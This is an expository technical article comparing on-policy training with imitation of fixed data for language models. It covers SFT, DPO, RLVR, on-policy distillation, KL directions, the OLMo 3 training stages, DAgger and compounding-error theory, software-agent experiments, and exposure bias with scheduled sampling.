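# What on-policy training teaches models that imitating fixed data cannot

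## Training on fixed data and training on a model's own outputs

On-policy training means training a model on outputs that its current version produced. When training on fixed data, developers instead collect examples from people, other models or older versions of the model, and the model learns to reproduce them. Developers of language models generally use both, starting with fixed data. The same choice exists outside language. For example, a network that steers a car in a driving game can copy recordings of a good driver, or it can drive and receive corrections for the situations it gets into, as in DAgger, an algorithm from 2011.

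Researchers have credited training on a model's own samples with recovery from errors, better generation, less forgetting of older abilities and a more accurate grasp of what the model knows. The most ambitious suggestion is that it also improves a model's self-model and situational awareness. A self-model is information inside a model about its own behavior, knowledge or internal states that it uses to predict, report or adjust them. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use. The suggestion is plausible, because a model that trains on its own outputs at least has examples of its own habits in the training data, but it is hard to check. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial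 training on a large body of text, can strongly affect how well Claude models do on introspective tasks. But post-training covers every method described below, and the paper's example is training against refusals, which could have its effect with or without the model's own samples. The question is which of these gains need a model's own samples and which come from other changes developers make at the same time.

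### Imitating a correct answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities define the model's policy, written π. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The complete sequence is called a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

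Suppose a model is learning to answer this question: "A shop buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 10 pencils and divides the rest equally between 2 shelves. How many pencils are on each shelf?" A correct answer has three steps: 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 10 = 26 and 26 ÷ 2 = 13.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply that answer and train the model to make each of its tokens more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the example answer y given the question x. The loss is a sum of one term per token, each conditioned on the correct earlier text, so when the model learns to predict 13, the lines above always contain 36 and 26.

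In a rollout, the model's earlier text may be wrong. Suppose the model writes 3 × 12 = 32. The next line is now 32 − 10, which appears nowhere in the example, and two further steps of correct arithmetic lead to 11. This mismatch between training on correct earlier text and generating from the model's own text is called exposure bias. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe how an early error can cascade into later predictions. How much harm this does in practice is an empirical question.

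SFT does lower some probabilities, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of 36 lowers that of 32. But this happens only at positions in the correct text. The model never trains on a complete wrong answer and gets no signal that such an answer is bad.

### Comparing answers and checking them

Now suppose someone compares two answers to the pencil question and prefers the one that ends in 13 to the one that ends in 11. The two answers form a preference pair. The usual way to learn from such pairs was to fit a separate reward model to them and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, minimizes

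$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π_θ the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference. Each log ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of one answer. At the start both log ratios are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the expression inside σ equals log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

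The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize the expected reward r minus β times the model's distance from the reference. The best policy under that objective is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's.

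Each DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

DPO can train on pairs of answers from any source. In the original method, the reference model generates both answers, people rank them once, and the dataset stays fixed. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current model during training and has them ranked as they are generated.

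Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires a way to check the result but no example answer. The model writes several rollouts for the pencil question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that end in 13 and 0 to the rest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) weights each rollout in the update by its reward minus the average reward of all rollouts for the same question. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Every token in a rollout gets the same weight, so the update lowers the probability of the entire rollout that began with 3 × 12 = 32, including its correct subtraction, 32 − 10 = 22. If all eight rollouts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

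On-policy distillation replaces the checker with a stronger teacher model, which scores each token of the answer the student writes, so training can penalize the specific token that is wrong. The method is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers use it in post-training.

### Two directions of KL divergence

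KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes c, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)). This is an average of the log ratio weighted by the first distribution, so swapping P and Q generally changes the result. With a teacher P and a student Q, D(P‖Q) is the forward KL and D(Q‖P) is the reverse KL.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. A teacher almost always opens the pencil problem in one of two good ways, using each equally often, and very rarely opens it in a bad way. There are two students, and neither matches the teacher exactly.

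| First line of the answer | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3 + 12 = 15 (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, even though that student starts wrongly 40 percent of the time. The narrow student's forward KL is high because it almost never uses an opening that the teacher uses half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student because it averages over what each student writes, and the broad student often writes something that the teacher almost never would.

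The choice of which model to sample from determines the direction of the KL, because the average weights each answer by how often that model produces it. When the answers come from the teacher, the average of log P − log Q estimates the forward KL. Training cannot change log P, so it can only lower this KL by raising log Q on the teacher's answers, which is SFT. When the answers come from the student, the average of log Q − log P estimates the reverse KL. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses this quantity as its training signal, token by token. The older reward objective also uses the reverse KL, since apart from a constant it equals −β times the reverse KL from the model to the best policy given above.

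Training a student on its own samples also limits what it can learn. A student that gives 12 + 12 + 12 no probability will never write it, so scoring the student's samples can't make it more likely. Thinking Machines Lab writes in a note that SFT can add new tokens to a model's repertoire, while reverse-KL methods concentrate on what the starting model could already produce.

Training on-policy, on text the student wrote, is a separate choice from using forward or reverse KL. When the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities is available, a trainer can compute either one at each position in the student's text. The basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues uses forward KL.

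### What changes besides the samples

When developers replace imitation of fixed data with on-policy training, four things usually change together.

1. **The earlier text.** In SFT someone else wrote the text that the model continues. In a rollout the model wrote it, mistakes included.
2. **The source of the target.** A fixed example reflects what its author knew. If a teacher's answer states a fact that the student has never met, SFT trains the student to assert it anyway. RLVR can only strengthen answers that the student already produces.
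3. **The penalty.** SFT has no bad answers in it. DPO and RLVR push particular answers down.
4. **Freshness.** A fixed dataset stays the same while the model improves. Rollouts change with the model, so old mistakes drop out of the data and new ones come in.

| Method | Who wrote the earlier text | Whose knowledge the target reflects | Are bad outputs pushed down? | Does the data change with the model? |
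|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | The author of the example | No | No |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Other models, people or an older version | The authors of the pairs and whoever ranked them | Yes, whole answers | No |
| Online DPO | The current model | The current model, filtered by the ranking | Yes, whole answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | The teacher | Yes, token by token | Yes |
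| RLVR | The current model | The current model, filtered by the checker | Yes, whole answers | Yes |

SFT and RLVR differ in whose text the model trains on, where the training signal comes from, and whether wrong answers are penalized, so a difference between the resulting models is little evidence of which factor caused it. Narrower comparisons are more informative. Comparing SFT on the preferred answers with DPO on the same pairs keeps the data fixed and adds a penalty on the rejected answers. Comparing SFT on a teacher's answers with on-policy distillation from the same teacher keeps the source of the training signal the same. Developers can also run SFT on the model's own correct answers, which trains it on text it generated earlier, without any penalty.

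Training methods also differ in how much feedback they give. Thinking Machines Lab describes the feedback in SFT and on-policy distillation as dense, because every token gets a signal, and in reinforcement learning as sparse, because a whole rollout gets one score. One method can therefore outperform another because it provides more information per answer, regardless of whether the model being trained wrote the answer.

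### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

To find out at which stage a behavior appears, researchers need the model as it stood after each training stage and the data used in that stage. The Allen Institute for AI has published the weights, intermediate checkpoints and training data for its OLMo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two main post-trained versions are Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

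The base model had already trained on instruction data and reasoning traces from other models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included them in "midtraining", a stage of 100 billion tokens that followed about 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Some of the material they prepared for midtraining, written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, exercises skills such as estimating a problem's difficulty and recovering from one's own errors. If the base model shows any self-assessment, that text is one possible source.

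SFT for Think uses about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote the answers for close to four fifths of them, covering most of the mathematics, code, science and precise instruction-following. DeepSeek-R1 wrote roughly an eighth, covering chat, safety, multilingual prompts and tables, and the rest came from existing datasets. The developers filtered out answers that mention other model developers and added 290 prompts about OLMo's identity, so at least some of what the model can say about itself comes from fixed data.

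The DPO pairs for Think also come from other models. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer, and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. This stage therefore penalizes rejected answers without using any of OLMo's own text. Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with imitation on a 7B development model. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone cut its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They conjecture that the preferred answers were weaker than what the model had already seen in SFT, so imitating them no longer helped, but contrasting them with worse answers still did. In this experiment, DPO improved on imitation without on-policy data.

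Only the last stage trains on OLMo's own outputs. Think RLVR uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat. No program can check the chat answers, so Qwen3 32B scores them, and the term "verifiable" applies only loosely to that part. To save time, one set of machines generates answers while another updates the weights, so the rollouts can come from slightly older versions of the model. The developers call this setup off-policy, but they correct for part of the mismatch and keep the lag short, which makes it close enough to on-policy training for most purposes.

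In a test on a 7B model with one run per condition, RLVR raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9 when it directly followed SFT, and from 72.7 to 74.1 when it followed DPO.

Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and trains on direct answers with the reasoning removed, including many from GPT-4.1. Its DPO data keeps the contrast between large and small Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode off, and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the answers of about twenty models. Some of those are OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of OLMo 3, but including them does not make the pairs on-policy. RLVR then uses about 172,000 prompts, with easier mathematics and code.

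The difference matters when interpreting other people's experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for instance, tests the OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoints in sequence and labels the last one Instruct, so the Instruct data is the data relevant to its results. In either version, the step from SFT to DPO adds new text as well as a penalty on rejected answers. The step from DPO to RLVR changes where the text comes from, where the training target comes from and how recently the data was generated, and it starts from a model that has already learned from rejected answers. Comparing the checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared, but finding out why requires a controlled run that changes only one of these things.

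## DAgger: teaching a driver to recover from its own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track, and the program learned to output the joystick position that the person had chosen for each screen image. This is supervised fine-tuning, which researchers call behavior cloning when the outputs are actions. A good driver rarely comes close to the edge, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back from it. The program steered slightly differently from the person, drifted to places the person had never been, and fell off the track. Recording more laps did not help, because each new lap looked much like the others.

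The same mismatch in text generation is called exposure bias. It is easier to study in a game, because researchers can put the learner in any situation, ask the expert what to do there, and count how often the learner falls off the track.

### Why small errors can add up

Let a run last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. J(π) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π\*) is that of the expert. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Until its first disagreement, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar, where its training puts no limit on its errors, and at worst it pays the full cost for the rest of the run, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives

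$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Under this bound, doubling the length of the run can quadruple the extra cost. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth really is quadratic. A model learns to predict the next output in a sequence from the previous correct output, and it errs with probability ε. At test time it gets its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T outputs is

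$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula applies, for example, to a model that should write a row of zeros and does so by copying the previous digit, with a chance ε of flipping it. After one flip, every digit is wrong until another flip corrects it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the model makes about 29 mistakes. If errors did not carry over, it would make 1, while the T²ε bound is 100, which is every digit. With ε = 0.001, the model makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 digits and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of mistakes.

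The picture changes if ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. Imagine a run in which the learner drives for the first k steps and the expert drives the rest. With k = 0 this is the expert's run, and with k = T it is the learner's. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, and the change matters only if the learner picks a different action there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the T changes gives

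$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The number u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If an expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small problems, in which an expert can recover after one step, after k steps or never. Cloning can have a cost on the order of T²ε in all three. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, can reduce this to kTε when recovery takes k steps, but no algorithm can avoid T²ε when recovery is impossible.

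A low error rate ε on the expert's states does not imply a low one on the learner's. In the row of zeros, u is 1 because an expert who takes over writes a zero immediately. A model that erred on only 1 percent of its own digits would make 1 mistake in 100, but the copying rule makes about 29. To do better, the model has to learn another rule, such as ignoring the previous digit, and nothing in the correct sequences favors that rule over copying.

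### The algorithm

DAgger is short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π\* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. With this mixture the expert acts a fraction β_i of the time and the learner acts the rest.
3. Run the mixed policy for T steps, one or more times, and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
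5. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to D, and keep the pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D with ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performs best in validation.

Usually β₁ is 1, so the first round is plain cloning. In the simplest version, the expert never drives after that and only supplies labels.

DAgger changes much less than moving from SFT to reinforcement learning does. The expert still supplies every target, and DAgger adds no reward and no penalty on bad actions beyond the one already in supervised learning. It changes only whose states the examples come from. Because D keeps the examples from old rounds, the training data also include states that earlier versions of the learner visited, so DAgger is only partly on-policy.

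Ross and colleagues show that the procedure works by treating it as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is that policy's error on the states the policy itself visits. The learner's average regret is its average loss minus that of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Training on all past rounds is a known strategy for this kind of game, called follow-the-leader, and its average regret shrinks toward zero over the rounds if the loss functions are bounded and strongly convex. At least one of the learner's policies must do as well as their average, and its loss is an error rate on its own states, which is what the uTε bound requires. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the sequence contains a policy whose extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best fixed policy on all the states collected.

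The guarantee does not directly cover deep neural networks, because their losses are not strongly convex. It is also weak when no policy available to the learner can imitate the expert both in the middle of the track and at its edge, because ε_N then stays large however many rounds there are.

### Three experiments

In Super Tux Kart, the learner steered using a linear function of the pixel colors in a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and it updated the steering five times a second. The track floats in space, and when the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. Ross and colleagues collected one lap per round, about 1,000 examples, for 20 rounds, and compared the methods at equal amounts of data. Cloning did not improve as they added laps. With SMILe, an earlier algorithm that builds up a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after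 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner could not see. A similar mismatch arises in language model hallucination. The learner used one linear classifier for each of four buttons to decide which to press. Each method got 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds, and the score was the average distance Mario traveled in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Under cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to it. DAgger's own runs included such moments, and the learner learned to get free.

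DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the expert played only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the play halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early rounds filled the dataset with near-identical images of a stuck Mario. The difference is small, but the same problem arises with language models, where a weak learner's own runs can be poor training material.

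The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of it and tested on the rest, rotating which tenth they held out. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82 percent right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The learner's earlier errors affect only a small part of its input in this task, and it can always use the image of the current letter to correct for them, so DAgger had less to fix.

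Each experiment kept the expert, the type of learner and the kind of target the same. Training on the states the learner itself reached helped, and it helped a lot in the two games. But all the learners were simple linear models, and in Mario they also lacked information that the expert had.

### When cloning does not pay the quadratic price

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, but a developer starts with a number of demonstrations and wants to know how good a policy they can produce. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out how different this is from asking how good a policy with a given error rate will be. In the example Ross and Bagnell used in 2010 to show quadratic growth, cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

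They then considered problems with |S| possible states, where the right action in a state may depend on the time step. With n demonstrations, any algorithm's worst-case loss is at least of order |S|T²/n, and cloning a deterministic expert already achieves that rate. The bound still holds if the learner can act for itself in n episodes and query the expert as it goes, so DAgger can't improve on cloning's worst-case rate.

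*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the square comes from. At each step, the learner has a roughly |S|/n chance of being in a state where it never saw the expert act. In the worst-case problem, it cannot recover from a wrong guess, so the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about |S|t/n. Summing this over T steps gives a total of order |S|T²/n. A learner that knows how actions change the state can plan its way back, which lowers the T² to T^1.5 without further access to the expert.

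DAgger also does better when mistakes are recoverable, as in the 2011 analysis. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives its rate on recoverable problems as u|S|T/n. With u = 1 and T = 100, that is a hundred times better than the worst case. When mistakes are not recoverable, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a variant of DAgger needs no more samples than cloning.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the advantage interaction seems to have when mistakes are recoverable largely disappears if the learner is trained with logarithmic loss, the loss used in SFT. This result requires that the set of policies the learner can represent, Π, contains the expert, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every token.

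Their argument looks at whole runs instead of single steps. The loss for a run is −log of the probability of its entire sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits the distribution over complete runs. With n demonstrations, the chance that the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert anywhere in a run falls in proportion to log|Π|/n. It makes no difference whether the expert or the learner is acting when this chance is measured, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's therefore costs nothing. If the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, one disagreement can lose at most R, and with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

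$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is expected reward, so the expert's value comes first. With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and 95 percent confidence, 1,400 demonstrations bring the learner to within 0.1 of the expert, and T does not appear in the formula.

The older analysis bounded the average error per step, multiplied by T to get the chance of any error in a run, and multiplied again by the loss from an error. Each part of this calculation can be exact for some problem, but under the two conditions the parts are not all exact at once. Foster and colleagues summarize the rates for cloning a deterministic expert as follows, leaving out constants, where Π_h is the set of rules available at step h.

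| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most R, however long the run | R log\|Π\| / n | T R log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |
| Up to 1 at every step, so R = T | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |

The quadratic rate still holds only when every step has its own parameters, which makes each step a separate learning problem. DAgger can then replace one factor of T with u. Almost all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no algorithm can in general do better than order T/n when there is a reward at every step. Their proof uses a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which u is 1 and the learner may query the expert online.

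An expert that samples its actions is harder to learn from, and most language models used as teachers sample their tokens. The loss then falls only as 1/√n. When rewards come at every step, learning a useful policy can again take a number of demonstrations proportional to T². This lower bound also applies to learners that query the expert online, so querying doesn't solve the problem in general either.

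Foster and colleagues tested whether cloning falls further behind the expert as tasks get longer. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure walks, and Beamrider, an Atari game, they varied the run from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average the same. The gap to the expert hardly changed with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. It grew a little in a car game where the driver avoids obstacles, and clearly in a text task where a small GPT-2 model had to close brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences also need a more complicated expert, and the size of the expert's weights grew with length, which fits the theory's dependence on |Π|.

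These experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert. In the kart experiment, by contrast, the learner was a linear function of a few hundred pixels, which probably could not reproduce a person's steering. Foster and colleagues also measured only cloning and did not compare it with an online method.

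### Experts that the learner cannot represent

Theorists call the learner misspecified when no policy in Π matches the expert, as is usual when a small model learns from a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the model that training picks with the best model in the class, using a distance between distributions over complete sequences. Even with unlimited data and a class of well-behaved models, next-token prediction can pick a model about T times as far from the expert as the best one. Compounding error returns, this time because training allocates the model's limited capacity across single tokens in a way that fits whole sequences poorly.

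Rohatgi and colleagues show that the learner does not, in principle, need its own samples, because another estimator gets within a constant factor of the best model using the same fixed demonstrations. But computing that estimator means solving a min-max problem over products of probability ratios, which is impractical. For a simplified class of language models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than next-token prediction.

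A factor of order T is unavoidable for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token. This includes some interactive methods, such as Forward, a predecessor of DAgger, so interaction does not always solve the problem. However, the proof relies on an extreme case in which the best model's distance from the expert is only 2^−T, which is negligible even when multiplied by T. It is not yet known whether the factor is also unavoidable when the mismatch is large enough to matter.

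Foster and colleagues give a two-step example where interaction helps. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn whatever happens. A learner that has only demonstrations must reproduce the pattern, which requires many demonstrations. With DAgger, the learner can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it in only a handful of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it explains the intuition behind DAgger better than the bounds in T do, since T is just 2 here.

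Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned this idea into a general result. A learner often does not need to copy the expert's exact choices, such as which of two equally good routes to take. It only needs to know the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward after each action if the expert acts from then on. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in states that the learner visits, and it needs only a set of candidate functions that contains the expert's value function. They also prove that no method using fixed demonstrations can learn efficiently under that assumption alone, even with only two candidate functions. A learner that takes a different but equally good route ends up in states that the demonstrations do not cover.

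They tested this in four simulated control tasks. The expert network had two layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 neurons each. Each method got 10 expert demonstrations or 10 rounds of labels, and the results are averages over 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well at the smallest size. DAgger trained the learner on states it had reached itself, but the target was still the expert's actions, which the small networks could not copy. In these tasks, a small learner needed both data from its own states and a target easier than the expert's actions.

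Another possible benefit of interaction is exploration. Foster and colleagues extend their lower-bound problem with a state that reveals which expert the learner is imitating. The expert never visits this state, so neither cloning nor DAgger uses it, but an algorithm that deliberately goes there identifies the expert almost at once. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) applies a related idea to simulated robots. Its method sends a separate explorer to states that are uncertain but relevant to the task, including those needed for recovery, and it improved imitation with the same amount of interaction. Sampling from the learner's current policy is therefore not always the best way to choose which states to ask the expert about.

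### Language-model agents

An agent that fixes software bugs may take dozens of turns, reading files, running tests and editing code. If it settles on the wrong file early, every later turn starts from a situation that a better agent would rarely have been in. Two groups have tried versions of DAgger on this problem, which is the same one the kart had.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the teacher supplies the target for that turn, and the student learns it with the ordinary SFT loss. In a variant, the student acts up to a certain turn and the teacher finishes the run. The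 scores below are the percentages of 466 tasks solved from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The mixed runs beat SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points with the same teacher. Each score has a sampling error of about two points on 466 tasks, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little, but the advantage over SFT appears in both students. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training on the student's states, because the SFT data contained only runs that passed the tests.

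Li and colleagues also measured the drift directly. They let the 4B student act alone and computed the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at the tokens the student wrote. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. Further SFT on the teacher's runs therefore moved the student away from its teacher in the situations the student created itself.

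On-policy distillation, which uses only the student's runs, did worse than mixing in the teacher, especially early in training. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students, whose runs fail so early that the teacher labels unproductive situations. This resembles the rounds in which Mario stood against a wall.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the student begin each run and switched to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. They kept only runs that passed the tests and removed those with long repetitive loops. The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 961 switched runs and 961 full expert runs added to its training data, it solved 23 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (4.6 percentage points)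 than with 2,000 full expert runs added. The two additions were nearly equal in size and contained only successful runs, so the gain most likely came from the unfamiliar situations the student had reached when the expert took over.

In the switched runs, the student saw its own turns as context but trained only on the expert's turns. The best mix of switched and full expert runs raised its score from 31.2 to 40.0 percent. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained it to reproduce its own turns from the same successful runs, it reached only 31.8 percent. Training on runs that the 32B student had completed entirely by itself made it considerably worse, even though those runs had also passed the tests. A 7-billion-parameter student, however, scored 17 percent on a smaller version of the benchmark whether or not it trained on its own turns.

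## Exposure bias: do a text model's own errors make it worse?

Lauffer and colleagues trained software agents with an expert that could take over from any situation the agent had reached. People who train a model to write captions or articles usually have no such expert, only finished texts written by people. Researchers have disagreed since 2015 about how much harm comes from exposure bias, the mismatch between those texts and the model's own.

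The work up to 2022 is now mainly of historical interest because it used recurrent networks and transformers far smaller than current models. But it produced the main arguments, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested some of them with better controls.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried the most direct remedy. At each step in a training sequence, the model receives the true previous token with probability ε, as usual, and otherwise receives one it generated itself. The target is always the next token of the human text. Because an untrained model generates noise, ε starts near 1 and falls during training. One of their schedules sets ε = k/(k + exp(i/k)) after i updates. With k = 1,000, half of the tokens the model receives are its own after about 6,900 updates.

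On image captions, scheduled sampling raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Bengio and colleagues used it in the system that won a 2015 captioning competition. Using random words in place of the model's own during training gave 29.2, so noise alone could explain only part of the gain. A model that always saw its own words during training scored 11.2. Scheduled sampling also helped in parsing, where most sentences have a single right answer. But the parsing dataset had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method helped by reducing the mismatch between training and use or only by reducing overfitting.

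The fixed target causes trouble as soon as the model's text departs from the human text. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which gave exposure bias its name, gives the example "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the original, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again. In DAgger, an expert would look at what the learner had written and end the sentence there. Scheduled sampling trains on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, but without the expert's new labels.

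Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the problem does not go away with more data. Suppose a corpus contains only two phrases, "olive oil" and "salt water", equally often. The program picks "salt water" as the training example, and the model generates "olive" as its first word. The target for the second word is still "water". If the model always sees its own first word, "oil" and "water" follow "olive" equally often in training, and the best it can do is to give each a probability of one half. If it sees its own word half of the time, the best prediction after "olive" is 75 percent "oil" and 25 percent "water". In general, for two-word sequences and a model that has the frequencies of the first word right, the optimum is

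$$Q(x_2|x_1) = \varepsilon P(x_2|x_1) + (1-\varepsilon) P(x_2)$$

where P is the true distribution and Q the model's. Unless ε is 1, the model that minimizes the loss is the wrong model. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward learning which words are common at each position and ignoring the words before them. Such a model does recover well from its own mistakes, because it pays no attention to them. As for the good captions, Huszár guessed that training had stopped before it reached this optimum. *Professor Forcing*, a 2016 paper on an adversarial alternative, accepts the objection while granting that scheduled sampling improves results on some tasks.

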